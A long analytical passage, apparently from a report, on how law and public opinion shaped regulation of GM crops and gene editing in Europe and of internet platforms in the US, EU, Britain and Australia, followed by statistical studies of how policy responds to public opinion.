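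These percentages overstate how settled opinion was, because they count only people with a decided view, about half of the sample. In 2005, 58 percent of the decided public across the enlarged EU opposed GM food. That was about 28 percent of everyone interviewed. About 21 percent were supporters, and the other half gave mixed answers or did not know. Converse would have expected many people to be undecided, even after a decade of headlines.

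One theory is that European attitudes toward GM food worsened because heavy news coverage of a controversy makes people uneasy, whatever the news is. Mohorčich reports research by George Gaskell, who led the survey team, in which press coverage of GM food grew more in Europe than in the United States before European attitudes worsened, although European reports were not reliably more negative. The theory may not apply to technologies with more obvious benefits.

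### Supermarkets first, then ministers

British shoppers reacted more slowly than Germans, who had already persuaded large food companies such as Nestlé and Unilever to avoid GM ingredients. In March 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would stop selling GM products. Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soya, spent £10 million that summer on advertisements that drew heavy criticism. In August the researcher Arpad Pusztai said on television that rats fed on GM potatoes had suffered stunted growth and weakened immune systems. The Royal Society later found his work flawed in many respects, but by then his claims had been reported around the world. In early 1999 Marks and Spencer and Sainsbury's, and later Tesco, promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

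Officials had already stopped approving GM crops after clearing a carnation in October 1998. At a meeting in June 1999, environment ministers from five countries signed a declaration calling for a suspension until there were rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Seven other governments signed another, which sought to block approvals until the products were shown to be harmless. Britain signed neither, arguing that ministers could not announce that they would disobey Community law. Almost everyone recognised the result as a moratorium, although it was never formally adopted.

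Britain also delayed commercial planting while the government paid for trials on 266 fields, which compared GM crops with ordinary ones. Of the four varieties tested, only a maize seemed better for wildlife. Fields of the other three, two kinds of oilseed rape and a beet, had fewer insects, including butterflies and bees. The trials gave some support to critics' worry about the countryside, but there was still little evidence for the public's main worry, that the food was unsafe. Ministers approved the maize in 2004, after a national public debate called "GM Nation?", but its developer, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks, blaming the conditions attached to the approval.

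### New rules, a trade ruling and opt-outs

A new directive in 2001 limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor products after sale. It also let governments take ethical concerns into account. Two regulations in 2003 set up safety assessments by a new European Food Safety Authority and required labels and records for GM products at every stage from farm to shop. In May 2004 the Commission approved a tinned sweetcorn after the committee and the Council failed to agree, as it had done with the maize in 1997. A spokesman for British retailers said he did not know anyone who would "even give it a trial".

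The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, claiming that American farmers were losing £180 million a year in maize exports alone. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or whether Europe could require approval before sale.

The ruling did little to expand the cultivation of genetically modified crops in Europe. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show any risk. More than half of them did so within months.

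### Three explanations of the transatlantic split

European policy only partly fits the familiar explanation that Europeans disliked GM food, Americans did not, and each government did what its voters wanted. Support in Europe fell before approvals stopped, but the explanation fits individual countries less well. The Netherlands, Spain and Finland signed the declaration that McManigal describes as blocking approvals until proof of safety, although at least 69 percent of the decided public in each country supported GM food in that year's survey. Britain, where support had slipped to 47 percent, refused to sign.

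The American half of the explanation is weaker still. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues*, a review of American polling, reports that in five surveys from 2001 to 2006 only about a quarter of Americans favoured introducing GM food into the national food supply, and that 46 percent were opposed in the last of them. In Europe in 2005, 27 percent agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The questions differed, and Americans were somewhat more favourable in other comparisons, but the difference in opinion seems far too small to explain the difference in law.

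Public awareness may explain more of the difference. In those American surveys, 60 percent believed that they had never eaten GM food, although processed food there commonly contained it. British newspapers had told readers about the GM soya before it arrived. A government can more easily ignore a lukewarm majority when few people know they are eating the food they dislike.

McManigal puts more weight on institutions. The Americans had a working system years before the first products, and agencies ran it with little interference from elected politicians. The European system was unfinished when the soya arrived, and it referred each disputed crop to people who answered to their own governments. In his account, Europe's early choice of a broad law based on process made a restrictive outcome likely.

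His best evidence is a second comparison, on human embryonic stem cell research, where Britain was permissive and the United States restrictive. A general British fear of biotechnology, or a general American enthusiasm for it, can therefore hardly explain why Europe was warier of GM food. In each case only the permissive country already had a trusted regulatory framework, which for stem cells was Britain's 1990 Act on embryo research.

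The institutional account does not fully explain the timing, though. The procedure that produced a stalemate after 1998 had produced approvals before then, and its formal default was still to approve. But the Commission no longer dared to use its power. One official told McManigal that there was "how it should be done written down in law" and then there was the politics. Europe's institutions gave opponents many opportunities to stop a crop, but they do not explain why so many governments wanted to stop one in 1998. McManigal himself accepts that any explanation without public opinion would be badly deficient.

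The third candidate is the food business. A few large chains dominated European retailing, so a handful of decisions could remove GM food from most shops, whereas American supermarkets were more numerous and regional. Mohorčich argues that each link in the supply chain depends on its buyers, so pressure on shops reaches processors and farmers. He finds something similar in the United States, where farmers dropped a GM potato after restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns against their french fries. No law required farmers to drop it. In both places, GM crops survived best where consumers could not easily see them. European farmers kept feeding their animals imported GM soya, and the 2003 rules did not require labels on the resulting meat and milk.

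Trade interests explain Europe's restrictions less well. European farms had little use for the early GM crops, since soya needs a warm climate and the pest that the insect-resistant maize was designed to kill was not a problem in Britain. A ban therefore cost American exporters a good deal but European farmers little, which helps explain why few of those farmers fought for the technology. But several of the six companies that dominated GM seed were European, so protecting domestic industry would not have been a simple motive for a ban.

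The retailers' decisions had the most effect on what people could buy, and they came before the ministers' meeting of June 1999. The retailers were responding to public opinion, or to their guess about it. Iceland's announcement revived a flagging boycott, so the chain seems to have led its customers as much as it followed them. The most likely sequence in Europe is that an early law left gaps, GM soya and BSE made those gaps frightening, campaigners and shops turned the fear into decisions about what was sold, and governments then used the many vetoes the law had given them. On this reading, law led opinion in 1990 and followed it in 1998 and 1999, and the early law helped determine how much effect later opinion could have.

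### Whether strict rules reassured people

The Commission hoped that labels, tracing and an independent food authority would restore confidence, but between 2002 and 2005 support for GM food among the decided public fell in thirteen of the fifteen older member states, stayed level in Spain and rose only in Italy. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that the new rules had done little to calm people's anxieties. Support fell mainly because fewer people thought that GM food was risky but worth it.

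From 1999 to 2002, in the middle of the moratorium, support rose in eleven of the fifteen countries. This is evidence against the idea, which the expressive theory of law might suggest, that strict rules confirmed people's fears. A moratorium is about as strong a warning as a government can give, and if warnings frighten people, support should have kept falling. Perhaps people relaxed while nothing was being approved, as the thermostat theory would predict. The survey can't confirm that either, because its question was whether GM food should be encouraged, not whether the rules should be tighter.

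By 1999, Austria, Luxembourg, France and Greece had all used the safeguard clause to impose national bans. Support in those four countries fell by an average of 19 points from 1996 to 1999, compared with about 12 points in the other eleven. The bans may have deepened suspicion, but the averages hide too much variation between countries to prove it. Austrian support was already at 31 percent before the ban and hardly changed afterwards, so the ban there looks like a result of opinion. Support fell 26 points in Luxembourg, which had a ban, and 25 points in neighbouring Belgium, which did not.

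The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* reports that support was lowest in countries that banned GM crops and highest in countries that grew them. Mohorčich cites evidence that consumers in places with mandatory labels are more critical of the technology. Here too, the laws may have shaped public opinion, or opinion may have shaped the laws.

The surveys can date a change to within about three years and show whether many countries shared it, but they can't separate the effects of events that happened close together. Between 1996 and 1999, those events included the aftermath of BSE, the soya, the maize, Monsanto's advertisements, the Pusztai affair and the supermarkets' withdrawal. Each survey also interviewed new people, so the results can't show who changed their mind. All fifteen countries received the 2003 labelling rules together, so there is no country without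 the rules to compare them with. A before-and-after study of a labelling law in Vermont, described later, did have such a comparison.

In 2005 surveys, Europeans thought both GM food and gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, were risky for society, but they supported gene therapy because they could see what it was for. This is evidence against the widespread belief, described by Gaskell, Allum and colleagues in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), that people reject GM food because they misjudge its risks and would accept it if trusted sources gave them accurate information. General optimism about biotechnology had returned to its 1991 level by 2005, so opposition to GM food was an exception and not a sign of hostility to science.

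In 2010, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters three to one across the EU, and supporters were not a majority in any member state. A Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, published in 2020, found that a median of 48 percent thought GM food unsafe to eat, 13 percent thought it safe, and 37 percent chose the option of saying they did not know enough.

### Gene-edited crops

Europe's 1990 decision to regulate a process caused problems when new methods appeared. Newer methods such as CRISPR can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with new mutagenesis techniques like these came under the GM law. A plant could therefore need full authorisation even if an identical one might have arisen by conventional breeding.

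On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation to change this. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical revision of the EU's GM rules in three decades. The regulation divides the new plants into two categories. Plants with simpler changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could produce, will count as conventional once the authorities have verified them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label, according to the European Commission. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* reports that governments can ban the cultivation of plants in the second category and that organic farmers may not use either category. The rules will apply from 17 July 2028.

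Some evidence suggests that the public draws a similar line. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55 percent supported making apples resistant to disease with genes from the same species or one that could breed with it, and 33 percent supported doing so with genes from elsewhere. But the survey was sixteen years old when the regulation passed, and the Commission's stated reasons were scientific progress, innovation and competitiveness. Opinion may have made the law easier to pass, but nothing suggests that voters asked for it. *EU pushes ahead on 'more innovative plant breeding'* (Ingredients Network, 2026) reports that consumer groups raised concerns before its adoption.

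England acted before the EU. Its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts plants and animals from the GM rules if their genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding, and the new rules for plants took effect in November 2025. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) states that the new EU regulation falls within the scope of the Windsor Framework, which keeps Northern Ireland under some EU law.

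In both England and the EU, food from the exempt plants will carry no GM label. Critics of the 1996 soya objected above all to having no choice, and that objection applies again, even though the exempt plants differ less from ordinary ones than the soya did. England's rules took effect more than two and a half years before the EU's will, so pollsters who ask the same questions in both places before July 2028 can compare opinion with and without the new rules. The 2003 labelling rules never allowed that kind of comparison.

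## The record on internet platforms, 1995 to today

The American law that did most to shape internet platforms began as a side issue in a fight about pornography, and Congress passed it before most Americans had been online. It protected the companies, whereas Europe's first law on GM crops gave critics several chances to stop a product.

### A law in two halves

In February 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced the Communications Decency Act, which made it illegal to knowingly send or show minors obscene or indecent material online, according to EFF, an online civil liberties group. The Senate backed the idea 84 to 16 in June. Less than three weeks later, *Time* ran a cover story, *Online Erotica*, that drew on a student's study other researchers soon discredited. The story came too late to explain the Senate's vote, but it was still recent when the House of Representatives took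 up the subject.

House Speaker Newt Gingrich called Exon's amendment "clearly a violation of free speech". Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, were already drafting an alternative that would keep federal regulators off the internet and help parents block material themselves.

Cox and Wyden were also reacting to a May 1995 New York court ruling on the online service Prodigy. Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints even if somebody else wrote it. A distributor, such as a library or newsstand, is liable only if it knew about the libel or had reason to know. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, a rival of Prodigy, as a distributor because it had no editorial control over what appeared on its forums. The New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it used screening software and "Board Leaders"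 to remove offensive messages.

In *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report, Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain that the judge blamed Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control. An online service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Cox called the ruling "backward".

Section 230 removed that incentive with two rules. The first, described earlier, bars treating a service as the publisher of what its users post. The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The House adopted the proposal in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4. Negotiators from the two chambers then put it into the same act as Exon's penalties, and President Clinton signed the act on 8 February 1996.

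Opponents of the penalties sued at once. They included citizen groups, people who published material online, and organisations from the computer and communications industries, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Adjudication on Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (1996). That court blocked the ban on indecent material in June 1996, and the Supreme Court struck it down a year later. Nobody had challenged Section 230, so the companies kept their protection after the courts removed the act's main duties.

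Judges then widened the protection. In 1995 an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threatening calls and asked AOL to remove the advertisement. AOL did so, but a similar one replaced it. He sued, arguing that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was a distributor that knew about the problem. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his claim as well, and most other appeals courts have followed it.

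Brannon and Holmes quote judges who doubt that Congress intended Section 230's immunity to be so broad. One wrote in 2019 that it now covers activities "undreamt of in 1996". Exceptions include federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain cases of sex trafficking.

### What Americans thought in the 1990s

The Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (October 1995) found that the number of Americans going online had more than doubled in the past year, but that few of them considered it essential. That same year, 42 percent of American adults had never heard of the internet, according to a 2014 retrospective by the centre, by then the Pew Research Center. There seems to be no poll from those years on whether an online service should be held responsible for its users' posts. Most people could not have had a settled view, so this is a clear case of law leading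 opinion.

The penalties had more public feeling behind them. A poll for the campaign group Morality in Media (1997), taken three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, found that 80 percent of Americans wanted vigorous enforcement of the federal laws against hard-core pornography, and 68 percent thought the government was not providing it. The group had an obvious interest in the result, and the question was not about the internet. But dislike of pornography was already familiar, so politicians could apply it to a new medium without waiting for voters to learn about that medium. The courts removed the penalties, although they fitted public feeling, and broadened the part of the act that few people knew existed.

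### Opinion after 2016

Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter grew under Section 230. Their reputations suffered after Russian agents used them to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

A few months later, Pew began asking Americans whether the government should regulate major technology companies more, less or at the current level. Pew has no earlier figure, so we cannot tell from its series how far the events of 2016 had already moved opinion. In 2018, 51 percent wanted more regulation. The share rose to 56 percent in 2021, fell to 44 percent in 2022 and returned to 51 percent in 2024 (Anderson 2024, *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies*). Over the same six years, the share wanting less regulation rose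 from 9 to 16 percent.

Pew's question measures demand for regulation relative to current policy, like R in the thermostat model. But new regulation cannot explain the 12-point drop in support between 2021 and 2022, because Congress had passed almost none. Support fell especially sharply among conservative Republicans, from 59 to 35 percent, according to the Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* Facebook and Twitter had suspended Donald Trump's accounts three months before the 2021 survey, which may explain part of the peak.

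Views of the companies themselves were steadier and more negative, so dislike of the platforms evidently did not determine what people wanted done about them. In 2024, 78 percent thought social media companies had too much political power, up from 72 percent in 2020. About two-thirds thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, the same share as in 2020.

The results of more recent polls depend heavily on wording. In early 2026, 67 percent of respondents to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) thought technology companies should be more regulated. But a few months earlier, 56 percent of the 1,991 adults surveyed by Change Research (2026) opposed any U.S. government role in overseeing or regulating major social media platforms. YouGov did not specify who would do the regulating. In the same YouGov poll, 47 percent trusted technology companies at least somewhat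 to use technology responsibly, compared with 37 percent for the U.S. government. Many Americans seem to want technology companies restrained but to doubt that the federal government is the right one to do it.

### Why majorities produced little federal law

About half the country has wanted stricter rules since 2018, but Congress has passed no general law on privacy or on how platforms moderate content. One reason is that few Americans consider the issue a priority, so a senator takes little risk by ignoring public support for stricter rules. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, very few name technology companies compared with the economy, immigration or the government itself.

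Section 230 has also survived partly because the parties disagree about what is wrong with it and want opposite remedies. Brannon and Holmes describe some bills that would reduce the protection for hosting content, so that sites remove more of it, and others that would reduce the protection for removing content, so that sites leave more up. This division matches what people believe about the companies. In 2024, 71 percent of Republicans thought that major technology companies favoured liberal views over conservative ones, while half of Democrats thought they treated both sides equally.

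Support for one possible remedy has also weakened. MediaPost's *Support For Online Content Restrictions Slips Among Americans, Pew Finds* reports that 51 percent of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, down from 55 percent in 2023.

The companies also became rich enough to defend themselves, as policy feedback theory predicts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. That spending shows effort but is weak evidence of influence. The stronger evidence of influence is that popular bills have often failed without being voted down. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, and the House never voted on it.

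Lobbying is not the only reason federal bills have stalled. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it stalled, largely because Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger rules. The federal bills on recombinant DNA had failed over the same issue in 1978.

Congress has acted when it could agree on a narrow target. In 2018 it made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Hardly anyone defends either practice, so members of both parties could vote for these laws without settling their disagreement over political speech.

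States have tried to fill the gap, but courts have often stopped them on free speech grounds. Change Research notes that federal judges have struck down laws requiring parents' permission for minors to use social media and laws restricting the algorithms that choose what young users see. In 2024 the Supreme Court also raised serious constitutional concerns about Texas and Florida laws meant to limit moderation based on political viewpoint. Even a legislature that follows public opinion closely may therefore have no law in force.

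### Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and the European Parliament backed a version by 621 votes to 10 in March 2014. The EU adopted it in April 2016, almost two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, about ten weeks after the scandal broke, so anyone who dates it from then could easily mistake it for a response.

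The scandal cannot have caused the GDPR, but public concern may still have contributed to it. In a Eurobarometer survey in late 2010, 70 percent of Europeans were concerned that companies might use their data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The Commission cited worries about data from the beginning, and in 2013, while Parliament was working on the text, the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance. But the survey asked people whether they were worried, not whether they wanted a particular law, and few of them probably followed the four-year negotiation.

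Europe also already had data protection authorities, which a 1995 directive required in every member state. As with GM crops, an early law had created officials whose job was to notice later problems. The Commission presented the GDPR as an update to that directive. Lobbyists were very active, and members of the Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, but Europe had few large platforms of its own to protect, and the regulation passed.

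Since 2000, an EU directive has protected hosting companies from liability for illegal content posted by users, as long as they do not know about the content or remove it promptly on finding out. Zeran had asked an American court to apply a similar rule. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, kept that principle and added duties. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as harm to minors or elections. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. By 2022 the platforms' faults had been in the news for years, so public concern came before the act. It is harder to say whether that concern caused the act, since the Commission was also trying to prevent member states from passing conflicting laws.

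The British case has a clearer link to a public event. In January 2019 the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself after viewing material about self-harm online, spoke publicly about what she had seen. The government published its plans to regulate platforms that April. The Online Safety Act, which makes the communications regulator Ofcom responsible for enforcing duties on platforms, became law in October 2023, four and a half years and several changes of prime minister later. Campaigning by bereaved families seems to have sustained public interest during that time, when Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict that it would fade.

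Some opposition to Britain's Online Safety Act appeared only after the law began to affect people directly. When adults in Britain began to encounter age checks on pornography sites and some social media in July 2025, more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the act. The signers were an issue public, meaning people who care strongly about a particular issue, but few of them had objected to the age-check rule while it was still in a bill.

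### Australia's ban

In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law requiring certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The requirement took effect on 10 December 2025. Children and parents face no penalty under the law. The regulator, eSafety, regards Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube as covered.

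The public favoured a ban before the government committed to one. When the law passed, Reuters reported YouGov polls showing 61 percent support in August 2024, before the official announcement, and 77 percent in November. The first figure suggests that the law followed opinion. The official proposal may have caused the later rise by persuading people that a ban was sensible, but by then both major parties were backing the idea and a newspaper group was campaigning for it. Nobody can separate these influences with only two polls and no comparison group.

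Parliament passed the bill about a week after its introduction. It could act that quickly because the demand was popular and simple, and because it could leave the hard question of how to check ages to the platforms and the regulator. The first results show that postponing this question caused problems.

Under Australia's social media ban for under-16s, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The number of children affected must be smaller, since one child can have several accounts. In a study of 408 adolescents published in the *British Medical Journal*, more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban began (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for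 under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13 and slightly lower at 14 and 15. Some used fake accounts, and others borrowed an account from a friend or relative.

A larger evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed more than 4,000 children and parents just before the ban took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months later. The children in these results were aged 10 to 15.

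| Measure | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who think most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who think those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who think accounts are common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
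| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who support the restrictions | 68.6% | 68.1% |

After Australia banned social media for young teenagers, account ownership among children fell by about ten percentage points. Half of the children who kept their accounts said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children reported using social media as often in March as before the ban, a finding that led the government to defend the law publicly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026).

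Parents' support for the ban hardly moved, even though many of their children were still online. It showed no visible thermostatic fall, and no sign of rising with familiarity. Parents and children did change their idea of what other people do, which fits the expressive theory of law. The simpler explanation is that they noticed what was happening, because children's belief that most others use social media fell by about as much as account ownership did. Either way, parents who feel less pressure to give in have gained something from the law, even if it is badly enforced.

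eSafety's first survey is a weak baseline for studying opinion. The law had passed a year earlier, and the government had launched a national publicity campaign in October 2025. Anyone whose mind changed on hearing about the ban had probably changed it already. The evaluation also has no comparison group outside Australia, and it has not yet asked the children whether they support the restrictions.

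Australia's regulator, eSafety, has blamed the platforms. Its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) describes cases in which users under 16 could repeat the same age check until they passed. Its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* names Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June 2026 the government moved to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October it was preparing to take the companies that own the five platforms to court (Stanciuc 2026, *Social media ban*).

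Other governments did not wait for these results. Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye as having moved towards similar laws, and 9to5Mac adds others, including Denmark, Germany, Malaysia and South Korea. The 9to5Mac list mixes countries that have bans with countries that have only announced plans. These governments could see that a democracy had passed a ban and that its voters liked it. In Kingdon's terms, Australia had supplied a ready-made solution to a problem already on many countries' agendas.

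### The United States in late 2026

Americans are less divided by party on children and social media than on technology companies in general. In a Pew survey of 9,750 adults in May and June 2026, 56 percent supported banning under-16s from social media and 21 percent opposed it (Gottfried and Anderson 2026, *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*). Among Republicans, 59 percent supported the ban, as did 54 percent of Democrats. Support for milder measures has grown since 2023, from 71 to 78 percent for checking users' ages and from 81 to 85 percent for requiring parents' consent.

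A Fox News poll of voters in late 2025 had found 64 percent in favor of a ban and 35 percent opposed, with support 17 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The two polls had different samples, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the clearest difference is that 23 percent of Pew's respondents were "not sure", while almost nobody in the Fox poll was undecided. Some of the party gap in the Fox poll may have come from people who would have answered "not sure" in Pew's.

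Agreement between the parties' voters has still not produced a federal law. In June 2026 the House passed a package of bills on children's online safety. An article in Techdirt opposed the package, warning that it would push services to check everybody's age. The Senate had a competing bill, and the chambers disagreed over a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to protect young users (Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026)). *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This would resemble the approach of 1996, when Congress included rules for the internet in a telecommunications bill.

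Section 230 is weakening in the courts faster than in Congress. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025, but the bill had not become law when a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court in California ruled on the protection in August 2026. The panel held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, which let thousands of lawsuits against social media companies go ahead. Techdirt objects that the law's main value was in ending weak cases early, before small websites ran up large legal bills. If that view is right, the ruling removes, without a vote by Congress, much of what platforms gained in 1996.

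## Statistical studies across many policy issues

Congress has passed few of the rules on technology companies that about half of Americans want, and a single case is not enough to tell whether that is normal. To find out, political scientists have compared public opinion with policy on hundreds of issues, though few of those issues involve technology.

### How often policy matches opinion

Policy is responsive if governments are more likely to adopt a measure as support for it grows. It is congruent if it matches what most people want. Suppose 55 percent of people in one state want a rule on facial recognition, 65 percent in another and 75 percent in a third, and only the third state has the rule. Policy is responsive, because the rule exists where support is highest, but it is congruent only in the third state, because most people in the other two want a rule they don't have.

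The older American results are fairly encouraging. Page and Shapiro found that policy matched opinion most closely after large, lasting shifts in opinion. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), write that in this and similar studies policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

Studies of congruence in the American states have less encouraging results. In a 2012 article, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies. Much as in the facial recognition example, they found policy highly responsive to opinion, yet it agreed with the majority only about half the time. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* examined 10 high-profile issues across all 50 states and found that states had the majority's preferred policy 59 percent of the time, 9 points better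 than random choice.

Majorities that want a policy change do especially badly in Washington. Among the proposals that Gilens and Page studied, those with narrow majority support became policy about 30 percent of the time, and those with 80 percent support only about 43 percent of the time. Majorities that oppose a change usually get their way, because a bill can fail at many points. The American record on platform legislation therefore looks fairly ordinary, since an evenly divided public would not normally get a new law.

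Opinion on most policy questions is also stable, so policy has few changes to follow. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58 percent of them, opinion never changed by as much as 6 points, the smallest change they could distinguish from sampling error. They found 556 significant changes, but only 13 percent were as large as 20 points, and these usually took many years. In Britain, by contrast, support for GM food among people with a decided view fell 20 points in three years.

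Page and Shapiro took this stability as an answer to Converse. Individuals may give shaky answers, they argued, but random errors cancel out across a large sample and leave a real collective opinion. They also argued that if everyone answered at random, every question would split evenly, whereas the actual results vary widely. That is a good argument against a public made up entirely of guessers, but it is weaker against Converse's mixed public, in which a small group with fixed views could still produce a different, stable majority on each question.

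### How the public reacts to policy

Wlezien first applied his thermostat model to American spending. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien extended it to Britain and Canada. They found that people in each country notice when spending rises or falls and adjust what they ask for, but how strongly they react depends on the country's institutions and on how important they think the issue is.

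Federalism seems to matter most among those institutions. Soroka (2017) used international surveys from 1985, 1990, 1996 and 2006 to estimate how public demand for more spending varied with actual spending, and whether this relationship differed in federal countries. He argues that dividing power between levels of government makes it harder for voters to tell how policy has changed. For example, a voter who hears that a state has cut a programme while the national government has expanded it may not know whether it has grown or shrunk overall.

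American technology law is an extreme case of this. Its rules come from Congress, federal agencies, states, cities and judges, and they sometimes cancel one another, as when courts block state laws on children's use of social media. Changes in regulation are also harder to measure than changes in spending, which researchers can count in dollars. A safety rule for laboratories has no such figure, so a thermostatic response to regulation is harder to detect even where it exists.

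### Affluent citizens and organised interests

Gilens and Page studied whose opinions policy follows. They used 1,779 national survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about specific changes in federal policy. Gilens had collected the questions for an earlier project, in which he and his assistants checked whether the government made each change within four years.

Gilens estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among those at the ninetieth percentile, who stood in for economic elites. The stand-in is rough, since a household at that level earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, which is comfortable but not what most people mean by elite. For organised interests, he recorded where a list of powerful lobbies and big-spending industries stood on each proposal. He combined their positions as

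A = ln(F + ½f + 1) − ln(O + ½o + 1)

where F and f are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and O and o the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. Five groups strongly opposed and none in favour give A = ln 1 − ln 6, or about −1.8. The logarithms make each extra group count for less, so going from one supporter to two raises A by 0.41, while going from ten to eleven raises it by only 0.09.

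Taken alone, the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64 on measures scaled from 0 to 1. When Gilens and Page put middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two influences held neutral, a proposal favoured by one in five affluent people had an 18 percent chance of adoption, compared with 45 percent for one favoured by four in five.

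Business groups had almost twice the combined influence of mass-membership groups such as trade unions because about twice as many of them took part in each policy dispute. Individual groups of the two kinds were about equally influential. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a position, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55 percent of cases and supported it in 36 percent.

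All three influences together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in what became policy. Crude measures may account for some of the rest, but much lawmaking probably depends on events that no general model includes, such as a quarrel between Harvard and the city of Cambridge.

### How seldom the rich and the middle disagree

Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans rarely disagree about policy. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups were on the same side in 89.6 percent of them. They then looked only at the 185 on which the groups disagreed.

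| Disputed proposals | Number | Became policy | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 | 58 |

The rich got their way in 98 of these disputes, or 53 percent, and the middle in 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did have an advantage in changing policy, since 37 percent of the proposals that only they favoured were adopted, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured.

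*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, by Enns, found that middle-income and affluent people usually favour the same policies most, even when they differ in how strongly they support them. Suppose 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52 and 40 percent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on each question, but both put schools first, so a politician who listened only to the affluent would still choose what the middle most wanted. Enns called this coincidental representation. The two groups' levels of support had a correlation of 0.94 across all the proposals, and 0.68 across those where they differed by more than 10 points. Bashir (2015) also criticised the statistical analysis.

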